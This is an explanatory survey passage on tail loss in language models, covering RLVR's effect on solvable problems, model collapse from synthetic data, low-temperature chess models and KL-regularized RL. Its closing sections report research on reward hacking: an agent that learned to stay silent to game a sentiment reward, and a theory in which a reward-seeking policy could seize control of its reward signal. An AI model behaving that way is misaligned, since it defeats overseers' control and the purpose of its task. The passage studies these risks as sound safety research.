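| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The reversals in the two smaller models are statistically solid, and neither larger model shows a reversal. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in success at one attempt comes with a loss at many attempts, but AceReason-Nemotron showed no such loss within 128 attempts.

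DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed on 33 problems that their starting model had solved at least once, and each solved about a dozen that the starting model had not. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model whose success rate on a problem stays at one in 128 still has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts. But chance can't easily explain why losses outnumbered gains by almost three to one.

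Success rates before training didn't determine which problems a model lost. The starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Zhou's simple threshold can't produce that difference. Yang suggests that the outcome depends on the wrong answers. If most of them are the same, training can reinforce that answer instead of the correct one. On the lost problems, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the trained models' output.

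Most of these solutions were very hard to recover. ProRL had lost 22 problems in an earlier test, and it still had not solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each, including 2,048 made without the nucleus sampling cut-off. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to nine lost problems, it finished correctly only 17% of the time.

In a controlled comparison, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, which is within the margin of error, though there was good evidence of an earlier loss for groups of eight. A group of 16 is almost four times as likely as a group of four to contain a solution that has a probability of 0.01. Larger groups should therefore have helped if the main cause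 were rare solutions missing from the groups, but they didn't.

### When training adds solutions

A language model gives every answer some probability, so a base model "lacks" a solution if it failed to produce it in a stated number of attempts. In that sense, reinforcement learning can add solutions even if it only strengthens existing skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the success rates of the steps in a long solution multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time.

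ProRL is the best-known case for the view that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that prolonged training kept adding solvable problems on some difficult programming tasks and on unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. This is compatible with Yang's finding that the ProRL model did worse on competition mathematics.

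A model can also gain and lose solvable problems in the same run. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. A single new success is weak evidence that a problem has become solvable, because an unchanged model could easily produce one if sampled again, but five or more would be unlikely by chance.

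They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which shifts probability to other answers. On difficult benchmarks, this raised success at 256 attempts above the base model's, while training only on problems the model already solved lowered it. However, the model could already solve many of the "unsolved" problems, but only rarely. If a problem has a 90% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, eight sampled answers will still all be wrong 93% of the time.

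Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026), attribute the conflicting results to how familiar the task is to the base model. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank, but not when they skipped the earlier training and started from random weights. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, but prolonged training made the network forget the common ones. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so new solutions increase coverage overall, while on familiar tasks such as mathematics, forgetting can outweigh the gains.

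The length of training matters as well. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model through early training. Success at 1,024 attempts rose and then levelled off without falling, while success at one attempt kept climbing, which makes it hard to treat the losses in small models as a general law. By contrast, in another November result, from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 2.1 points at one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts, a drop that would equal one problem on a 30-problem test.

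### Keeping rare correct solutions

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. When Yuan and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the training problems instead of five, average success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

They also designed a method that gives most weight to problems with no correct answer in a group of eight and ignores those with four or more. On a set of olympiad problems, it matched the base model's 78.5% at 256 attempts, while a standard method fell to 68.7%. At one attempt it scored 37.1%, above the base model's 28.5% but below GRPO's 39.6%, so keeping the rare solutions lowered single-attempt accuracy somewhat relative to GRPO.

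Other methods try to preserve different solutions to the same problem. If three answers in a group of eight use a common correct method and one uses a rare one, all four get the same advantage, but the common method gets three times as much total reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its outcome's share of the group, which makes the totals equal. On a small artificial task with four equally good outcomes, ordinary GRPO ended up producing only one, while the modified version kept all four. The correction can't help a solution that never appears in a group.

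Hints can make a rare correct solution appear. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, had another model suggest a technique for each problem, such as "generating functions", without solving it. They added these hints to some of the training prompts and taught the model to use what it found even when the hints were absent. With eight answers per problem, this method averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests with one attempt per question, compared with 48.7% for ordinary GRPO with 32 answers and 45.1% with 64.

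Solutions can also come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. In Yang's controlled comparison, supervised training on reference solutions gave about half of GRPO's gain at one attempt, but after 4,096 attempts the supervised model still solved 24 more of the 3,000 problems than the base model.

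## Model collapse when models train on model output

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and the web pages they collect for training now include many AI-generated ones. If each new model learns partly from the output of earlier ones, small losses of rare outputs can add up. Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse, and the tail of the distribution usually disappears first.

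### Why the tail goes first

In the simplest version of the loop, a model trains on a set of examples and then produces a new set of the same size. The next model trains only on that new set. Each round is called a generation.

Suppose that each training set has 1,000 examples and that each model copies the frequencies it sees, like the coin model described earlier. An item with a true frequency of 0.1% has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the first set. If it is missing, the first model gives it a probability of zero, and it can't return because every later model trains on text derived from that model's output. An item with a true frequency of 10% has about a one in 10^46 chance of being missing from the first set.

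An item that survives one generation can still vanish in the next. The chance that the 0.001 item has disappeared is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Its average frequency across many runs stays at 0.001 because, in the runs where it survives, it is on average about six times as common by the tenth generation. Eventually only one item is left. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the chance of any given item being the last one equals its original frequency. The 0.001 item therefore has a 99.9% chance of vanishing, and otherwise becomes the only output.

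Real language models generalize, so they lose less of the tail than a model that only copies the frequencies in its training data. But a model that generalizes can still lose its tail. For example, a bell curve tends to narrow when it is repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from the previous fit.

Suppose each generation fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood to n samples from the previous curve. The fitted variance is the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. The samples' own mean is the centre that minimises this average, so the fitted variance is, on average, only 1 − 1/n times the previous curve's variance. After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With 100 samples per generation, the curve loses an average of 1% of its variance each generation and about half after 69 generations.

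Halving the variance makes outputs more than one original standard deviation above the mean about half as common, and those more than three original standard deviations above it about 120 times rarer.

The usual bias correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant across generations, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random errors multiply. If the variance rises by 10% in one generation and falls by 10% in the next, it ends up 1% below where it started. The average stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few chains of models.

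### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues published their paper in *Nature*, and it made the term widely known. They name three sources of error:

- Statistical error comes from having a finite number of samples. They consider it the main source.
- Expressivity error occurs when the model can't represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks.
- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, including the choice of objective.

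They also distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original distribution and is often much less varied.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then used it to generate a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

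Fine-tuning lowered the original model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, with five passes through the data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also received a random tenth of the original data, and the paper reports only minor degradation. That version used ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not explain all of the difference.

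Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some strings that the first model would almost never have generated. These errors formed a new, growing tail as the tail of the real distribution shrank, so simply counting improbable outputs might not have revealed the loss.

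The experiment probably overstates how much of the tail loss comes from training on model output. It generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search would remove much of the tail in every generation even if each model had learned its training data perfectly.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Discarding all earlier data after each generation is unrealistic, since human writing stays on the web when a new model appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of replacing data and accumulating it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

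The error on test stories rose with each generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when the data accumulated. Because the accumulating models had more data, the researchers also tried replacing the old data with purely generated text, in amounts that grew to match the accumulated data. The error still rose, though more slowly.

The paper explains the difference using linear regression, where each model fits a straight line to noisy data and then generates new noisy data for the next model. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool and adds error proportional to 1/i². The table gives the total error after 100 generations, in units of the first model's error.

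| Training data | Error added by generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output, fixed amount | 1 | 100 |
| Latest output, growing amount | 1/i | 5.2 |
| All data so far | at most 1/i² | at most 1.6 |

However many generations follow, the total with accumulation stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Kazdan and colleagues for the normal distribution: if all data accumulate, the expected variance settles at sin(x)/x times its starting value, where x is π/√n and n is the number of samples per generation. With 100 samples per generation, the total loss of variance is about 1.6%, compared with 1% in every generation when new data replace the old and the model is fitted by maximum likelihood.

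Increasing the amount of data also helps. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, proves for simple models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain available. In the bell-curve example, if the number of samples starts at 100 and doubles each generation, the variance is expected to fall by only about 2% in total, even when each generation's data replace the previous generation's.

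But Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as a steadily growing average error, and a model can avoid that while losing rare outputs. Their experiment with pictures of faces shows this, using variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it. With accumulation, the test error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

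Accumulation also can't restore anything that the first dataset lacked. In the copying example, an item that appears among the first 1,000 examples stays in the pool permanently, but there is still a 37% chance of missing it at the start. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), models trained on accumulated data also end up worse than a model trained only on the real data.

Fresh human data can restore what earlier generations lost. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses training sets in which a share α of the examples is fresh in every generation. When each generation's errors are small, an error made m generations ago shrinks to (1 − α)^(2m) of its original size. After ten generations, about 12% of an error remains if a tenth of the data is fresh, and about a millionth remains if half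 is.

Fresh data don't remove every source of drift. Diffusion models normally stop just before removing the last of the noise, because the final steps are numerically unstable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that the leftover noise builds up over generations even if every model learns perfectly. This noise blurs fine structure, such as small separate peaks, more than the overall average and spread. Stopping later in each successive round can prevent the build-up.

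The source of synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data comes from a model with only stable sources, but collapse occurs when unstable sources contaminate the training data.

### Eight definitions of collapse

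Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight in 28 papers. Three concern the average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern the model's distribution: its variance falls to zero, whole modes vanish or merge, the real tail disappears, or the model produces outputs that the real distribution doesn't contain. The eighth is a change in how performance improves with more data.

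Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. When Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained a face-image generator, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed to the levelling off in the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

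The founding paper also uses more than one definition of model collapse. It proves that the distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts away from the original's. The variance shrinking to zero adds only a limited amount to that distance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the paper's language-model experiment, perplexity rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

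If developers keep adding data and improving its quality, Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of the real tail, but they do not expect error to grow catastrophically or without limit. They say it is unclear how much of the tail will be lost and how quickly. They knew of no work connecting definitions of collapse based on the distribution's shape to whether data accumulate. The reassuring results on accumulation mostly concern average error, to which the tail contributes little.

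They also argue that collapse would be extremely slow. In the copying example, the number of generations until only one item remains grows with the number of samples. Given the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.

That estimate doesn't show how quickly rare items disappear. With 1,000 samples per generation, it takes roughly 2,000 generations until only one item remains, but 37% of items with a frequency of 0.001 are gone after the first. A larger dataset makes any particular item less likely to be lost, but there will always be rarer items, with a frequency of about one in the size of the dataset, that have the same 37% chance of being missing.

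### When filtering removes a minority

When developers train on model output, they usually keep only the samples that pass some test, and a good test can remove errors before the next model learns them. Qiao and colleagues show how this filtering can also remove the tail if the test compares samples with an incomplete set of real examples. Their main case is a hospital or bank that can't share its records. It might judge synthetic data by how closely they resemble its own patients or customers, and would then mistake valid examples of other groups for errors.

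In one theorem, each generation fits a bell curve to all the data so far, including the original real data, then samples from the curve and adds only the samples closest to a preferred point to the data. The curve's centre moves to that point and its variance falls to zero. Keeping the old data doesn't prevent this, because the original examples become an ever smaller share of the data.

Suppose that each generation adds to the training pool a large batch, as big as the original dataset, made up of the half of the model's samples closest to the centre. The middle half of a bell curve has only about 14% of the curve's variance, so each new batch is much narrower than the pool it joins. The pool keeps 57% of its original variance after one generation, 14% after ten and 2% after a hundred. If the batches were equally large but unfiltered, the pool would lose almost no variance.

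Qiao and colleagues also tested filtering on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each generation they kept a quarter of the pictures they produced. When they used only photographs of airplanes as the reference, the training set quickly lost variety.

In another test, the reference was skewed towards some classes. After ten generations, keeping the pictures closest to the average of the reference gave a recall of 0.35, compared with 0.48 for keeping pictures at random. Precision was also slightly lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.53, so the filter reduced variety without improving quality.

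The result depends on the data. On face images, the same filter raised recall from 0.28 to 0.46, perhaps because faces are similar enough for a skewed reference to remain useful. The experimental conditions were also harsher than the theorem's, since the researchers left the real training images out of the accumulated pool.

Their remedy lets several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging their raw data. With the skewed reference sets, the better of two versions had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The remedy requires the institutions' combined data to include the minority.

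Best-of-N, which Qiao and colleagues name as an example, is also a filter of this kind. If developers train each model on the previous model's highest-scoring outputs, the score replaces the reference, and any type of good output that the score underrates will become rarer with each generation. Using best-of-N only to select a response leaves the model unchanged, so the next user can still sample that type of output.

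### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Testing whether a rare group will survive normally means running the whole loop many times. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, published in November, propose a cheaper way that needs only single generations:

1. Train many separate models on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model produces the rare group.
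2. Calculate the probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set, given its mixture of fresh real data and model output.
3. Combine the two to get the probability of moving from any count to any other in one generation, and apply this repeatedly.

Each training set had 128 examples. A loop counted as a failure if, after six generations, the model produced the most typical members of the rare group less than half as often as it should. The experiments covered ten kinds of model on simple two-dimensional data. For nine of them, the forecast probability of failure was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a type of diffusion model, the error was 16.4 points. That model's behaviour kept changing from one generation to the next, so measurements of a single generation were a poor basis for the forecast.

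The researchers also used small images of clothing, with T-shirts as the common group and bags as the rare one. In one setting, bags made up 20% of the real data, 72 of the 128 training examples were fresh, and the researchers added noise to the model's output before reusing it. The method predicted a 34.6% chance of failure, and 35.4% of the loops failed.

The same experiment shows that counting the pictures in each class can miss a loss. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, about the correct share. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their correct frequency. The noise had made realistic bags less common while distorting some T-shirts so that they were misclassified as bags.

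These experiments are very small. The method also requires the developer to choose a rare group in advance and recognize its members. It could help protect a known minority, such as text in a particular dialect, but it can't detect the loss of rare outputs that nobody thought to track.

### Synthetic data in pre-training

Developers deliberately add much of the synthetic text used in training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the largest study of this practice covered here. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. For the first, a model rewrote web pages, either in clear prose or as questions and answers. For the second, a model wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

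With large amounts of data, training on a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30%.

Textbook-style text was riskier. Models trained only on it had notably higher error on ordinary text, and models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbook-style text did worse than those trained on web text alone. When the share was one-third, the mixture did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens. For smaller models and datasets, the best share of textbook-style text was often below 5%.

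The results probably differ because a rewritten page still takes its content from a person. The textbooks' content came mostly from the model, so it was largely limited to what the model tended to write about a topic.

Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better for training than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better than text from the 8-billion model and sometimes gave worse results.

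These results count against the strongest warnings about collapse. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues had found that even 1% of synthetic data could cause it. But the study by Kang and colleagues covers only one generation and measures average error. It also found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text. The benefits of synthetic text outweighed that narrowing on average, but some loss could still have occurred in the tail.

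### How exposed deployed models are

Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages available to web crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026.

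Signs of AI authorship are more common on newer pages. Pew Research Center found them on 35% of pages dated after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. But Pew warns that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and that these aren't a random selection. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the company Graphite, in which mainly AI-generated articles have made up around half of new articles since early 2025. Their share of the whole web can still grow, because new pages are being added to a much older stock that is mostly human-written.

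These figures depend on software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, and none of them measures the share of model-written text in any model's training data. Developers filter web pages before using them, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading companies hold large collections of text written before chatbots became common.

A rough calculation suggests that accidental contamination is still a minor cause of tail erosion. Suppose that a quarter of the texts in a training set are machine-written, and that these include none of some rare kind that makes up one in 1,000 of the human texts. That kind then makes up one in 1,333 of the whole set. By the 3/p rule, a model that learned these frequencies exactly would need about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000 to have a 95% chance of producing at least one such text. If half of the set were machine-written, it would need 6,000. The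 number of samples needed would rise tenfold only if nine-tenths of the set were machine-written.

Deliberate use of synthetic data probably matters more, because developers choose what it contains and often draw it from very few models. Among developers that have disclosed the practice, Kang and colleagues cite Microsoft, which trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style synthetic text, and Meta, which gave Llama 4 a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning. Phi-4's developers reported better reasoning but acknowledged risks of weaker factual grounding and more invented facts. Olmo 3's Think models, described earlier, lost most of their variety while training on solutions from two other AI systems.

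Runaway collapse is unlikely while developers keep human text in the training data and continue to add more. Loss of part of the tail is much harder to rule out, because the studies of pre-training measured average error, and the studies that followed rare groups used small models and simple data. To measure the effect on a deployed model, researchers would need to compare the probabilities that successive versions, trained with and without the synthetic data, assign to the same rare human texts.

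## Whether a model's rare outputs are exceptional work or mistakes

Losing part of the tail matters only if that part contained valuable outputs. Many of a model's rare outputs are mistakes, and operators remove them on purpose by sampling at a low temperature. In one experiment, low-temperature sampling produced chess models that played better than any of the players whose games they had learned from.

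### Improbable, rare among people, and excellent

Arguments about tails often confuse three properties of an output: low probability under the model, rarity in what people produce, and excellence. An output can have any one of these without the other two.

- **Only improbable under the model.** An answer that a fifth of people prefer, and that is no better than the majority's, can fall to about one in a million after preference training with a weak penalty.
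- **Only rare among people.** Few human authors name a heroine Elara. Some models do it again and again, and the stories are no better for it.
- **Only excellent.** When an opponent captures a queen with an unprotected piece, taking that piece is usually the best move. Almost every player finds it, and so does any competent chess model.

Exceptional research is excellent work that people rarely produce, but it is not necessarily improbable under a particular model. Nor is low probability a sign of excellence, because the improbable outputs of models trained on text also include ill-formed sequences that nobody would write, and the models give these sequences too much probability.

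### How cutting the tail made chess models stronger

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a chess website. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the text of each game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

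At a temperature of 0.001, a model almost always plays its most likely move. At that setting, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. At a temperature of 1, no model surpassed the players it was trained on.

A model that learns perfectly from many players gives each move the average of the probabilities the players give it. If it samples from those probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' expected results, which can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature removes this limit because the model then plays the move that would win a vote among the players.

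Suppose players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six weaker moves, at 10% each. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, the model plays the best move 73% of the time. At 0.25 it does so 98% of the time, more often than any player in the group.

The gains in the experiment came mostly from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably until making one serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders, so a majority vote over their moves would exclude the blunders.

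A model can avoid blunders without finding outstanding moves. The model trained on the weakest players played Stockfish's top-ranked move 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1, and only 29.6% of the time at the lowest temperature.

### When the vote goes wrong

The same procedure suppresses a good move that few players find. Suppose 5% of players see a winning sacrifice, 60% make a natural but inferior capture, and the other 35% split evenly among seven weak moves. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of the sacrifice falls from 5% to about one in 21,000. By the 3/p rule, one needs 60 samples at a temperature of 1 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 62,000 at 0.25.

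But a minority answer can win the vote if the others disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues prove this for specialists who each know one subject and guess at random on the rest. With ten specialists and ten possible answers, the right answer gets 19% of the probability, 10% from the specialist who knows it and 9% from the others' guesses. Each wrong answer gets only 9%, so sampling at a low temperature selects the right one. If the other nine specialists share a misconception, their wrong answer gets 90% and wins.

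Errors in the data therefore have to differ from one source to another. In common positions, moves were most varied in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least varied in those of players rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Their explanation fits the third model's failure, but three datasets are too few to establish it. The measure of variety also leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique.

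In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors by simulating experts in a world of fictional facts. Each expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and the experts' errors were independent. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts got more than 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

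Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote won't always help. They describe two other ways for a model to outperform its sources. One depends on experts writing more about what they know. If a tenth of people know the right answer and everyone else shares the same mistake, the right answer appears more often than the mistake in the training text once each expert writes more than nine times as much on the subject as each non-expert.

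The other is generalization. A model may learn from one source that a scientist was born in a certain town, and from another which country the town is in. It can then name the scientist's country of birth, even if no source did. So the model's most likely answer can be one that nobody has written.

None of this shows that a low temperature helps a model produce exceptional work. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

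### Why a careful imitator keeps acts that nobody would take

Reinforcement learning can turn a model's rare outputs into its usual ones, which is dangerous if those outputs are bad. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an agent that seeks reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of a model trained to imitate people the developers trust. Developers train many chatbots in a broadly similar way.

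The limit would be strict if the developers could measure the divergence from the people themselves, because any act those people would never take would make the divergence infinite. But the developers have only the imitator, and KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. So a model can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the model is far from the people.

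Suppose people never take some disastrous action, while the imitator and the agent each take it 0.1% of the time. Training the imitator lowers the forward KL, KL(people ‖ imitator), which is only about 0.001 here. The agent's penalty is the reverse KL, KL(agent ‖ imitator), which is zero. But KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that people never take.

The agent can also take the action every time. If the imitator takes it one time in 1,000, the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). A limit of 10 nats lets the agent always produce any behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of one in 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats lowers that probability to one in 485 million.

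A limit on KL divergence is also a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, and makes no action more than ten times as likely. An agent limited only to the same 2.3 nats could take a one-in-a-million action about 20% of the time, because the limit applies only to an average and the agent can leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

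The theorem explains why even an ideal imitator would give some probability to acts that its demonstrators would never take. This imitator considers every program that might describe how the people behave. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and the weight then rises or falls with how well the program predicts what the people do. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the people well so far.
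2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. If the variant is 20 bits longer, its starting weight is about a millionth of the original's.
4. The two programs have made identical predictions, so past data can't change the ratio between their weights.
5. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. The agent can adopt that behaviour for a total of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

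The number of extra bits depends mainly on how short a program can describe the reward and the new event, not on how trustworthy the people are. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after a vast amount of driving.

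The theory assumes an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that no computer could carry out exactly. A real network may give such variants much more or less weight. The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward fits within the budget, but not that training would find it. The safety conclusion also assumes that such a policy would be harmful, for example because the surest way to maximize reward is to seize control of the reward signal.

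### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, using conversations between a teacher and a student. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines, and an agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward based on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The agent's total KL divergence from the same Mixtral model was limited to 10 or 20 nats.

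With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more. It used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with less success.

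GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, so a small divergence per token is little reassurance when the text is long.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved more than 10 nats from the people being imitated, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the imitator, Mixtral. Mixtral would then have given this rare behaviour too much probability, which is the opposite of tail erosion.

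The experiment supports only part of the theory. It involved no unprecedented event, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. But the silent teacher shows how a reward can select a behaviour that is rare, improbable and bad.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose. For example:

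| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Plausible model 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Plausible model 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the demonstrator, which solves the triangle problem.

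The imitator's safety comes from deliberate tail erosion. If action C is a brilliant idea that only model 2 predicts, the imitator will never take it on its own. The human demonstrator can still supply it when the imitator asks for help.

In a toy example, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an assistant learning by imitation to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients. The assistant had about half a million possible models of the demonstrator to consider. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it requested help an average of 487 times, or about 4% of the time. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

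Real demonstrators are harder to model. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the online post announcing the method, one reader described a case with N possible models where the imitator has to ask for help on all N decisions. The number of requests then grows as one over the true model's starting probability, and that probability could be extremely small. One of the method's designers accepted this as a worst case but thought it unrealistic.

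The guarantee also fails if the set of possible models doesn't include the true one. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation for large language models. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that staying this close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

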